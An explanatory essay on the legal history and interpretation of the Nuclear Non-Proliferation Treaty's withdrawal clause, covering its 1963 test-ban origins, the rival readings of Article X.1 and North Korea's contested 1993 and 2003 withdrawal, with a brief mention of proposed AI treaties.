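# The right to leave an unequal treaty, from North Korea's exit from the NPT to proposed AI agreements

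## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbid, and to whom?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)*. Almost every country in the world belongs to it. Under the treaty, five states may keep nuclear weapons, while all other members undertake not to acquire them and accept inspection. Any party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, in 2003, and governments still disagree about whether that withdrawal was valid.

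### Two ranks and the bargain between them

Article IX.3 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China. They are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever its size or technical ability.

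The 1967 cutoff is fixed, so India and Pakistan, which exploded their first devices later, could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states and would have to give up their weapons to do it. The non-nuclear-weapon states cannot change the cutoff on their own. Under Article VIII.2, an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, and that majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each of the five can therefore block any change to its own status. This makes the NPT a two-tier treaty, one that gives some parties rights it denies to others.

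In *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2024), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, calls the exchange between nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states a "grand bargain". Five of the treaty's articles contain the terms of this bargain.

Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping or encouraging a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire them. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, and from seeking help in making them. No article explicitly grants the five a right to their arsenals, but they may keep them because the ban on making and acquiring nuclear weapons applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states.

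Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. Each must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, an intergovernmental body in Vienna, that covers all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that no state diverts this material to weapons. A state has this duty even if it is not a member of the agency. North Korea announced in June 1994 that it was leaving the IAEA, but according to NTI this did not affect its safeguards obligations. All parties to the treaty, including the nuclear-weapon states, may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only under safeguards.

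In return the lower rank gets two things. Article IV recognises the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy, without discrimination, so long as they respect Articles I and II, and it commits those that have the technology to share it. But some of this technology can also be used to make weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb, so a state may come close to a weapon without breaking any rule, and then leave the treaty. Specialists use the term "breakout" for the last step, in which the state quickly builds a forbidden capability from technology that the treaty allowed.

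In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, states without them also get a commitment to negotiate disarmament. Article VI obliges every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that states must also conclude those negotiations, but it set no deadline.

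The treaty is much more precise about safeguards than about disarmament. Article III gave the original non-nuclear-weapon parties 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to start negotiating their safeguards agreements, and eighteen months from the start of negotiations to bring them into force. Article VI has no deadline beyond the words "at an early date", and no inspectorate. Inspections can reveal cheating by a non-nuclear-weapon state, but it is much harder to show that a nuclear-weapon state has negotiated in bad faith.

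### Who belongs

Governments could see the inequality from the beginning, and some held back. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the notes to a reprint of the text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The IAEA's country-by-country record shows that Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and that the abstainers included France, India, Brazil and Argentina. Of the 25 states that opposed the resolution or abstained, only India has never joined. Some states took decades to join. France and China, two of the five that the treaty favours, became parties only in 1992, and Brazil in 1998.

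India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only members of the United Nations that have never joined the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. The first three have nuclear weapons, although Israel neither confirms nor denies having them. South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011, has none. A treaty binds only states that have consented to it, so none of the four has broken the NPT by staying outside. North Korea, by contrast, joined in 1985 and so took on the duties of a non-nuclear-weapon state before it built its bombs.

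That history makes the number of parties uncertain. UNODA's overview page, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, puts the number of states that have joined at 191. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea. NTI counts 191 parties but lists North Korea as a non-member, which is inconsistent because the total reaches 191 only if North Korea is included. Of the United Nations' 193 members, all but four have joined, which makes 189, and the Holy See and the State of Palestine bring the total to 191.

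There are two figures because the treaty creates no body with the power to rule on whether a withdrawal counts. The NPT has three depositaries, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. These governments keep the treaty's official records, receive documents such as ratifications and notify the other parties. Under general treaty law, a depositary checks whether a document is in proper form and must act impartially. If a state disputes how a depositary has done its job, the depositary refers the question to the other states instead of deciding it.

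The dispute continues. In May 2026, the parties met at the United Nations for a Review Conference, which they normally hold every five years to examine how the treaty is working. During the conference, North Korea's envoy Kim Song accused the United States and others of "groundlessly calling into question" his country's status (Euronews, 2026). North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, and outside estimates put its arsenal at dozens of warheads.

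### How long the treaty lasts, and how a state can leave it

Article X.1, the supreme-interests clause, gives every party, whether or not it is a nuclear-weapon state, the right to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice to all other parties and the Security Council, and must state what the events are.

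Article X.2 gave the NPT an initial term of 25 years, then required a conference to extend it, by a majority vote of the parties, either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, according to the text of its decision reprinted on America's Best History, a popular history site. On 11 May it extended the treaty indefinitely. It also passed a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

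In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Had they chosen a series of fixed periods, dissatisfied states could have bargained over each renewal, perhaps for faster disarmament. Review Conferences continue, but the treaty no longer depends on them for its survival. The inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states now has no end date, and Article X.1 is the only way to leave the treaty under its text.

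### The general rules on treaties

States conduct arguments about withdrawal in the language of the law of treaties, the general rules on making, keeping and ending agreements between states. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (VCLT)* (1969) codifies most of them. Four matter here:

- A state must perform in good faith every treaty that is in force for it (Article 26).
- A state may withdraw from a treaty in the way that the treaty's own terms provide (Article 54).
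- A state may revoke a notice of withdrawal at any time before the notice takes effect (Article 68).
- A state that withdraws remains responsible for breaches it committed while it was a party.

The Convention does not state the last rule in that form. Article 70 frees a departing state from performing the treaty any further, but preserves the obligations and legal situations that arose under it before the state left. Article 73 does not address a state's responsibility for wrongful acts, which a separate body of international law governs. Leaving therefore does not excuse violations the state committed while it was still a party.

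Christer Ahlström, then deputy director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examined North Korea's exit from the NPT and the United States' 2002 withdrawal from a treaty limiting missile defences. His chapter, *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, concluded that neither withdrawal broke the principle that states must honour agreements, because each government used a clause in the treaty it was leaving. The chapter still distinguished the two cases, because North Korea had already violated the NPT when it invoked the clause. Good faith might also limit how a state uses such a clause. The American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* considers it arguable that custom requires a state to decide in good faith that its supreme interests are in jeopardy, but adds that the NPT has no mechanism for judging whether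 it did.

The word "custom" matters because the Vienna Convention does not apply directly to the NPT. Article 4 limits the Convention to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them, and it first entered into force in January 1980, more than eleven years after the NPT opened for signature. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the official record of participation, lists 118 parties. North Korea is not one of them, and the United States and Iran have signed without ratifying. The four rules above still bind all these states as customary international law, which applies to states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, whether or not they have signed anything. NYCLA, a New York lawyers' association, takes this view of the NPT specifically. It is the usual position and fairly safe for those four rules, but some of the Convention's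 procedural details may not have the same standing.

The UN applied this reasoning to North Korea in 1997. That August, North Korea notified the UN Secretary-General that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty of 1966, in protest at a critical resolution by a UN sub-commission. In the United Nations' *Notification de la Republique populaire democratique de Coree* (1997), the UN's lawyers noted that North Korea was not a party to the Vienna Convention and that the Convention was not retroactive, but they applied its rules as a reflection of custom. The Covenant has no exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Convention, a state cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The lawyers found neither, and concluded that North Korea could leave only if all the other parties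 agreed. A withdrawal clause can therefore determine whether a state has a right to leave. Without the clause in Article X.1, a state that wanted to leave the NPT would have faced the same rule.

The law of treaties offers much less help to a state that objects to a treaty as unequal. The Convention makes a treaty void if it was procured by the unlawful threat or use of force, and lets a state escape a treaty that it was induced to join by fraud, but it does not make lopsided terms a ground of invalidity. A few governments tried to read the Convention more broadly. Afghanistan and Morocco declared that a rule protecting boundary treaties from claims of changed circumstances should not protect unequal or inequitable ones, and Argentina objected to their statements. Cuba announced that the rules on invalidity and termination applied to earlier treaties it had negotiated "under conditions of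 inequality". These statements grew out of older disputes over territory, sovereignty and concessions, and they would give a non-nuclear-weapon state little basis for challenging a treaty that it ratified itself.

A non-nuclear-weapon state cannot change its rank or wait for the treaty to expire, but Article X.1 lets it withdraw after giving notice. Perhaps each of these states therefore renews its consent to its lower rank for as long as it stays. Or perhaps the right is worth little to a state that would face sanctions or attack for using it, and reduces the security of the states that remain. The people now drafting proposals for AI treaties have to decide whether to include a similar clause, so it matters beyond nuclear weapons whether a right to leave changes the nature of an unequal treaty.

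## What must a state do to withdraw, and why was the clause written that way?

Article X.1 has three sentences. The first grants the right to withdraw and sets the conditions for using it, the second requires advance notice, and the third requires the departing state to explain itself. Most of the wording comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, compare the two clauses word by word. Set against Article IV of the test ban treaty, which the American Presidency Project reprints, Article X.1 divides like this:

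| Words of Article X.1 | Origin |
|---|---|
| "Each Party shall in exercising its national sovereignty have the right to withdraw" | Test ban treaty |
| "if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" | Test ban treaty |
| "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" | Test ban treaty |
| Notice "to all other Parties to the Treaty" | Test ban treaty |
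| Notice "to the United Nations Security Council" | New in the NPT |
| "three months in advance" | Test ban treaty |
| "a statement of the extraordinary events it regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests" | New in the NPT |

Nothing in the text makes withdrawal depend on anyone's approval.

### The bargain over the test ban clause

The older wording came out of a few days of argument in Moscow in July 1963 between Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Hailsham for the United Kingdom and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. The Western delegations arrived with a draft, first presented in August 1962, that listed specific grounds for leaving. These included another party's failure to meet its obligations and a nuclear explosion by a state outside the treaty that might endanger the withdrawing party's security (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005, *The Right to Withdraw from the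 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*). Nielsen and Simpson add a third ground, explosions that nobody could trace. The draft also let a state that wanted to leave call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

Gromyko wanted no withdrawal clause. The State Department's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* records his view that mentioning withdrawal would reduce the treaty's effect on public opinion. Hailsham admitted that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. But the Soviet side had already said it would reconsider its position if France went on testing, and Harriman had the same worry about China. Hailsham, a lawyer, thought it better to write such circumstances down, and he pointed out that without a notice requirement a party might leave suddenly.

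Harriman's main argument concerned the US Senate, where the treaty needed 67 votes. According to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*, he told Gromyko the next day that a withdrawal clause was "absolutely essential" for ratification and that without one the Senate would attach a reservation that Moscow would like even less. He offered to call it a "duration" clause if the word "withdrawal" sounded unpleasant. Gromyko then produced his own text, which presented withdrawal as an exercise of every state's sovereignty and did not mention violators.

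US officials thought this far too loose. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records that Harriman asked to replace the Soviet phrase "extraordinary circumstances" with a reference to a nuclear explosion in one of the banned environments. He also wanted a time limit, so that no party could use an explosion in the distant past to justify leaving. Gromyko refused both requests. He said a state that decided some event compelled it to withdraw would be "absolutely free to do so" and to explain why. Hailsham asked whether he would object to any definition tied to a nuclear event, even one that did not imply a violation, and Gromyko said yes. He said broader language would cover explosions, and everyone present would understand that it meant explosions.

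Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, told the delegation to hold firm. He wrote in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that the Soviet wording would let a party cancel the treaty on 90 days' notice "for any reason whatever". Rusk also argued that a state always has the power to abandon a treaty when its supreme interests are at stake, but has a right to do so only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal.

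Gromyko gave way in part on 20 July. According to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*, he offered to add the words "related to the contents of the treaty" to meet the complaint that a state could leave for reasons far beyond the treaty. Two days later, the delegations changed "contents" to "subject matter" and "circumstances" to "events" in the English text and left the Russian unchanged, according to *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*.

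This record bears on how to read the NPT. The subject-matter condition was a concession to a government that had refused a clause without it, so it is hard to argue that the words have no effect. The change from "circumstances" to "events" was a matter of translation, so it gives little support to the argument that an "event" must be sudden rather than a situation that has lasted for years.

The sources give two reasons why Gromyko wanted vague wording. In the telegrams, he objects to singling out possible violators. Bunn and Timerbaev, relying on Timerbaev's history of Soviet policy, write that he did not want to hint to China that the three governments had its future conduct in mind. Both may be true, since China was the state most likely to test and least likely to join.

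### What changed in Geneva

The NPT negotiations took place mainly in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967 and a further draft on 11 March 1968. As before, the Soviet Union argued that a detailed withdrawal clause was unnecessary because a state always has a sovereign right to leave a treaty. It also feared that describing one way out would imply that there was no other. The Americans again said that the Senate would require a clause.

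Nielsen and Simpson find it unclear why the Senate would have needed a withdrawal clause. For the test ban, Bunn and Timerbaev explain that some senators might have insisted on the freedom to resume tests above ground if China began them, as it did in 1964. The NPT did not restrict American weapons in that way, so perhaps senators had come to expect the clause in nuclear treaties.

Article X.1 accommodates both governments' positions. The words "in exercising its national sovereignty" acknowledge the right that the Soviet Union said already existed, and the rest of the clause sets conditions on using it. That claimed right did not help North Korea when it tried to leave the human rights covenant in 1997. Nielsen and Simpson cite the view that a clause like Article X.1 leaves a state free to rely on the general rules of treaty law as well, such as those on another party's breach or a fundamental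 change of circumstances.

Italy and West Germany had other concerns, and because both could have built nuclear weapons, the treaty would have achieved much less without them. According to Nielsen and Simpson, who draw on a 1991 study by George Bunn and two colleagues, the two countries hoped to keep open the possibility that a European institution might one day have its own nuclear weapons, and they did not want to renounce such weapons for ever. They also objected to a treaty of unlimited duration under which the armed states had no duty to disarm, because it might "forever divide the world into haves and have-nots". The concessions to them included an initial term of 25 years, the right to withdraw, and a conference to review how the treaty was working.

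West Germany had no seat on the committee. But in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Roland Timerbaev* (2016), Timerbaev, who helped draft the treaty for the Soviet Union, remembered that the West German ambassador was always in Geneva, and said that Germany "was behind everything". The Germans and Italians got a clause loose enough to cover their greatest fear, the end of the NATO alliance that protected them. Rusk named the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war as events that could justify withdrawal, though neither would be a nuclear event in the narrow sense that his delegation had demanded in Moscow.

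The NPT added to the test ban text that notice of withdrawal must also go to the Security Council and must include a statement of events. Brazil objected to notifying the Council. It argued that the UN Charter gives the Council a role in keeping the peace, not in treaty withdrawals, and that some Council members might not be parties to the NPT. Brazil also wanted the departing state to notify only the depositaries instead of every party. Nielsen and Simpson speculate that its rivalry with Argentina may have been one reason. Romania proposed deleting the statement of events, arguing that only the government concerned could decide what its notice should contain.

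The American delegate answered in February 1968 that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate replied at greater length on 12 March that the other parties should hear the reasons for a withdrawal only from the departing state, and that a statement sent directly to the Council would help it do its work. The UN Charter mostly governs what the Council may then do. Brazil and Romania won no changes. Nobody seems to have objected to the three months' notice, which the NPT took over from the test ban treaty. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 2005) describes the period as time for members of the Council to consult, find out more and negotiate a response.

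It is uncertain how deliberate these additions were. Nielsen and Simpson assume that the drafters made them on purpose, and the Soviet reply of March 1968 supports that. Timerbaev, however, called Article X "a matter of compromise" and said that he had put all his effort into Articles I, II and III, which took almost a year, and had wanted to finish the rest as quickly as possible. He was describing his own part, nearly fifty years later, but his account is a reason not to read too much into single words.

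### The grounds that other states proposed

Several delegations tried to change the grounds on which a state could leave. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who served in Geneva, recorded their proposals in his 1980 history of the treaty, which is the source for Nielsen and Simpson's account.

Egypt's delegate said that withdrawal should not be a matter of absolute discretion, but should depend on a party's failure to observe the treaty or on a third state supplying nuclear weapons to another. Bunn and Timerbaev cite this speech as support for the joint American and Soviet text. But they date it to 3 March 1966, well over a year before the identical drafts appeared, and the final clause does not contain the limits Egypt described. The speech makes more sense as a proposal that the drafters left out.

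Burma asked for a clause that would make failure to carry out the disarmament article in good faith a basis for withdrawal. This was the only proposal that expressly tied the right to leave to the conduct of the nuclear-armed states.

Nigeria twice proposed changes to the withdrawal clause. Its amendment to the August 1967 drafts would have let a state withdraw if the aims of the treaty "are being frustrated", if other states' refusal to join threatened the balance of power in its region, or if any other extraordinary events jeopardized its supreme interests. The words about frustrated aims would probably have covered a failure to disarm, though they do not mention it. Canada criticised the amendment, mainly because states might delay ratifying to see whether their neighbours would join. In 1968 Nigeria proposed a much looser version, which added "important international developments" to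 the permitted grounds, lowered "supreme interests" to "national interests", and allowed a state to leave when those interests were merely likely to suffer.

Brazil's amendment would also have let a party withdraw over circumstances that "have arisen or may arise" and that "may affect" its supreme interest. The adopted text uses the past tense throughout, so a state has to point to something that has already happened and already jeopardized its interests.

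Burma's proposal would therefore have tied exit directly to a failure to disarm, and Nigeria's first amendment would have done so by implication. Egypt's formula would have covered such a failure only if the treaty made disarmament an obligation that a party could violate. Brazil proposed changes to timing, and Romania proposed changes to paperwork.

The defeat of these proposals did not settle whether a state could withdraw over a failure to disarm. Some non-nuclear-weapon states argued during the negotiations that if the nuclear-weapon states blatantly disregarded the aim of disarmament, other parties might come to regard this as an extraordinary event under the existing wording. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, accepts that reading. Under Burma's clause, a state would apparently have had to show only that the nuclear-weapon states had not negotiated in good faith. Under Article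 X.1, it must also decide that their failure has jeopardized its own supreme interests, a claim that is harder to maintain when the state has lived with that failure for decades.

The debate was mostly about what a law-abiding state might do when others broke the treaty or stayed outside it. Nielsen and Simpson note that the negotiators seem to have given little thought to a party that left when neither had happened.

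### Who decides whether the conditions are met?

The main dispute about Article X.1 is over the words "if it decides". Many lawyers think these words make the clause self-judging, meaning that the withdrawing state alone determines whether its reasons meet the conditions. Others think the state needs real grounds related to the treaty, and that the other parties and the Security Council may judge whether it has them.

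Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues from the text that the clause is self-judging. It grants a right to "each party", and the words "if it decides" come before all the conditions, so they govern all of them, including whether the events relate to the treaty's subject. The third sentence repeats the point by requiring the state to describe only the events that "it regards" as having harmed its interests. Shaker, who heard the debates, also concluded that the withdrawing party alone decides whether extraordinary events exist. Evans adds that the clause has no review procedure. The test ban talks strengthen this argument, because the Western draft of 1962 provided for a conference to assess the situation and the negotiators dropped it.

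Joyner also relies on what states have done. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, under a nearly identical clause, President Bush cited a changed world and future attacks by terrorists and rogue states, but did not clearly identify any extraordinary event. Joyner says no government challenged the validity of those reasons. In 2007 the United States told the NPT parties that the treaty gives no one the power to stop a withdrawal whose reasons the international community considers frivolous or improper.

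Bunn and Timerbaev defend the real-grounds reading. They argue that the right is qualified, because a party may leave only over extraordinary events that relate to nuclear non-proliferation and have jeopardised its supreme interests. The NPT's negotiators added to the test ban clause a requirement that the state send the Security Council a statement of its reasons. Bunn and Timerbaev think this would have little point if nobody could assess the reasons. They criticise the United States for claiming in 2005 that withdrawal was simply a "sovereign right", which they find inconsistent with its position when it negotiated the treaty. Russia's silence in 2002 is weak evidence of what some 190 states accepted in the NPT, because the missile treaty had only two parties and did not require notice to the Security Council.

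Both sides accept that a state must use the clause in good faith. For Joyner, this means the state must be sincere and must not use its stated reasons as a pretext. Evans thinks the duty makes a subjective test only slightly more objective and is mostly of practical value. On this view, other states are more likely to accept a withdrawal if the government cites reasonable grounds, in events that have already occurred, than if it offers feeble excuses for doing something the treaty forbids. Anthony Aust, a specialist in treaty law whom Nielsen and Simpson quote, takes a position in between. He reads the words "if it decides" as giving the state discretion, but thinks the duty to make a statement means the state must "have grounds for its decision".

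The text better supports the self-judging reading. The Soviet reply of 1968 explains why the Security Council should receive a state's reasons, but it does not claim that the Council may declare them inadequate and so void the withdrawal. Shaker, too, described the additions as a further restraint on hasty withdrawal that left the basic right intact. But the self-judging reading goes too far in giving the subject-matter condition almost no effect, because the United States had insisted on that condition before it would accept the clause. A state can judge its own reasons and still owe the other parties an intelligible account of how those reasons relate to nuclear weapons.

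A narrower disagreement is over whether a defective notice prevents withdrawal. Nielsen and Simpson treat the notices, the statement and the waiting period as conditions that a party must meet to withdraw legally. Joyner follows the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada, who regards them as duties. On his view, a state that fails to notify some of the parties, or describes the events too briefly, has broken the treaty and may owe reparation, but it has still left. Asada compares these duties to the rule that a state acting in self-defence must report to the Security Council. States often fail to report, but the omission does not stop an act from counting as self-defence.

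The parties could resolve these questions by agreeing on an interpretation of the clause. Nielsen (2008), in *Interpreting the withdrawal clause*, describes broad support for doing so at a preparatory meeting in 2007. A Review Conference is the obvious place to reach such an agreement, but conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, and only three of the first seven had adopted one. The United States also held that these documents record political agreement at a particular moment and have no legal force. Nielsen therefore suggested a separate text, expressly labeled as an agreement on the meaning of Article X.1, because interpreters must take such agreements into account under the Vienna Convention.

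### A state that cites a trade embargo

An example shows how much the choice of reading matters. Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state buys most of its fuel and grain from a larger neighbour. The two quarrel over their border, the neighbour stops all trade, and the state gives notice of withdrawal under Article X.1, citing the embargo.

On the self-judging reading, the state can leave because it has decided that the embargo is extraordinary, relates to the treaty and jeopardizes its supreme interests, and its decision on those points is final. Good faith would matter only if the embargo were a pretext, for instance if the government had decided a year earlier to build a bomb and had been waiting for an excuse.

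On the real-grounds reading, the same notice fails because a halt in the cross-border grain trade has no evident connection with nuclear weapons. Bunn and Timerbaev rejected one of North Korea's reasons, a military exercise that involved no nuclear weapons, partly because it lacked such a connection. A total embargo may well be extraordinary. It may also threaten supreme interests if the shortages endanger the state's survival, although Evans, following other scholars, takes "supreme interests" to mean security interests, which would exclude mere economic loss.

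Whether an embargo relates to the treaty's subject matter depends on the kind of embargo. If a neighbour cuts off reactor fuel and nuclear equipment, the state can point to Article IV, and the connection with the treaty is plain. General sanctions meant to force a state to stop enriching uranium are a harder case. Joyner lists sanctions over the nuclear programme among Iran's complaints. Such sanctions are economic but have a nuclear purpose, so they probably relate to the subject matter even on the real-grounds reading. The state would still have to show that they had jeopardized its supreme interests. Brazil's rejected wording would have covered a mere threat of an embargo, but the adopted text would not.

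Evans suggests a broader view of the subject matter, in which arms control treaties are tied to security in general. Even the border embargo might then qualify. But if any serious quarrel between states qualifies, the condition excludes very little and comes close to the clause Rusk refused in 1963.

Three months after giving notice over the border embargo, the state would consider itself free of the treaty and could send the inspectors home. A government that took the real-grounds view would say that the state was still a party and had broken its safeguards obligations by expelling them.

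## Did North Korea validly leave the treaty?

North Korea sent international inspectors home at the end of December 2002. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, because it was resuming a notice of withdrawal it had issued in March 1993 and suspended that June. This gave the other parties one day's warning in 2003, but the treaty requires three months. The usual view is that North Korea left anyway, on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement. That is probably right, but there is a serious argument that it is still a party, and no court or international body has settled the matter.

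### The plutonium dispute and the notice of 1993

As du Preez and Potter explain in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003), North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 only after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of nuclear assistance. Article III gave it eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but it took more than six years, until 10 April 1992.

*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) covers the dispute that followed. In May 1992 North Korea gave the agency an inventory of its nuclear material, and inspectors began to check it. The inventory included plutonium that North Korea said it had separated from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. By July the inspectors had found that their samples did not fit this account, because the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the leftover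 waste. The agency could not rule out that North Korea had separated more plutonium in secret, and did not know whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

Waste from an undeclared operation would help settle the question, so the agency asked to take samples at two sites in the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Its officials had visited one of them in September 1992 but had seen only a one-storey building under military control. They later learned that it had a level below ground. North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work. It also objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, formally requested a special inspection. The safeguards agreement allowed this, but the IAEA had never used the power before, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea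 and the NPT*. The agency's Board of Governors backed Blix on 25 February.

North Korea replied with a withdrawal statement on 12 March 1993, giving two reasons. The first was that the United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a joint military exercise that North Korea called a rehearsal for nuclear war. The second was that, according to North Korea, some IAEA officials had given up their impartiality by demanding to inspect military sites based on American intelligence. In the same statement, the government gave its conditions for changing its mind, saying it would hold to its position until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the IAEA became impartial again.

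Blix answered the same day that the treaty and the safeguards agreement would stay in force for another three months. North Korea still refused to admit inspectors. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

On 11 May 1993 the Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to reconsider its announcement, reaffirm its commitment to the treaty and comply with its safeguards agreement. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which it can impose binding measures on any state. Bunn and Timerbaev write that China wanted the United States to negotiate with North Korea and would not agree to force it to stay.

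### Suspension, freeze and collapse

After negotiations, the United States and North Korea issued a joint statement on 11 June 1993, the day before the notice would have taken effect. The United States gave assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons. North Korea announced that it had unilaterally decided to suspend its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. It did not revoke its notice or set an end date for the suspension.

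In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its plutonium-producing reactor without inspectors present, although the IAEA had said it needed to watch the unloading to reconstruct the programme's history. The United States seriously considered military action. A visit by former President Jimmy Carter in June helped defuse the crisis, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

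North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium production, to come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement and to remain a party to the NPT. The United States promised heavy fuel oil, two light-water power reactors, steps towards normal relations and formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The freeze held under IAEA verification, so North Korea produced no plutonium for eight years. But the agency never managed to verify the 1992 inventory, which had started the dispute.

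In October 2002 American officials told North Korea that they had evidence of a programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea at first seemed to confirm this and later denied it. In November the United States announced that it would suspend the oil shipments. North Korea called the decision a "wanton violation" of the Agreed Framework, according to a chronology by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. On 12 December it told the IAEA that it would lift the freeze the next day, in a message the Atomic Archive has put online as *Letter from the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003). It also ordered the inspectors to leave, according to Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's Board called on North Korea to readmit the inspectors.

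Four days later North Korea declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal from the NPT", according to the Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003). The United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003) reports that its UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, gave the effective date as 11 January. The President of the Security Council received the official letter on the morning of Friday 10 January. UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003) quotes him as saying that members would consult on it the following week, by which time North Korea would, by its own count, have already left.

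### Can a state pause its notice for almost ten years?

Article X.1 requires three months' notice, so a notice given on 12 March 1993 would have taken effect on 12 June. North Korea suspended the notice on 11 June, after 91 days, with one day left. Bunn and Timerbaev say 89 days had passed, apparently because they treat three months as ninety days. But a ninety-day notice would have taken effect on 10 June, the day before the suspension.

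The effective date depends on what the suspension did to the notice:

| Legal effect of the suspension | Date of exit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It stopped the clock, and North Korea restarted it on 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003 | The other parties had one day to respond |
| It ended the 1993 notice, and the letter of January 2003 was a new one | 10 April 2003 | North Korea denied that it needed to give a new notice |
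| It had no effect, because a state can only revoke a notice, so the 1993 notice ran out | 12 June 1993 | North Korea later promised to remain a party, and the IAEA continued to apply the safeguards agreement |
| It ended the 1993 notice, and the letter of January 2003 was invalid because it did not allow three months | None; North Korea is still a party | A shortage of time becomes less important as time passes |

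Nobody seems to defend the 1993 date, but North Korea's own date is more defensible than critics usually allow. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state cancel its withdrawal, so North Korea could argue that a state may also take the smaller step of postponing withdrawal, which keeps it in the treaty for longer. Other governments appeared to accept the suspension. The United States joined in the statement that recorded it, and the UN Security Council (1994) took note of North Korea's "decision to suspend its withdrawal" when it welcomed progress on inspections. North Korea claimed in 2003 that it had enjoyed a "unique status" in the intervening years.

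But postponement can deprive the other parties and the Security Council of the time they need to respond. Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal* that the resumed notice left the Council a single day. If a state can pause its notice for as long as it likes, it can use up nearly all of the notice period once and then keep a permanent right to leave at a day's notice. A pause of a few weeks to let talks finish would be easier to defend.

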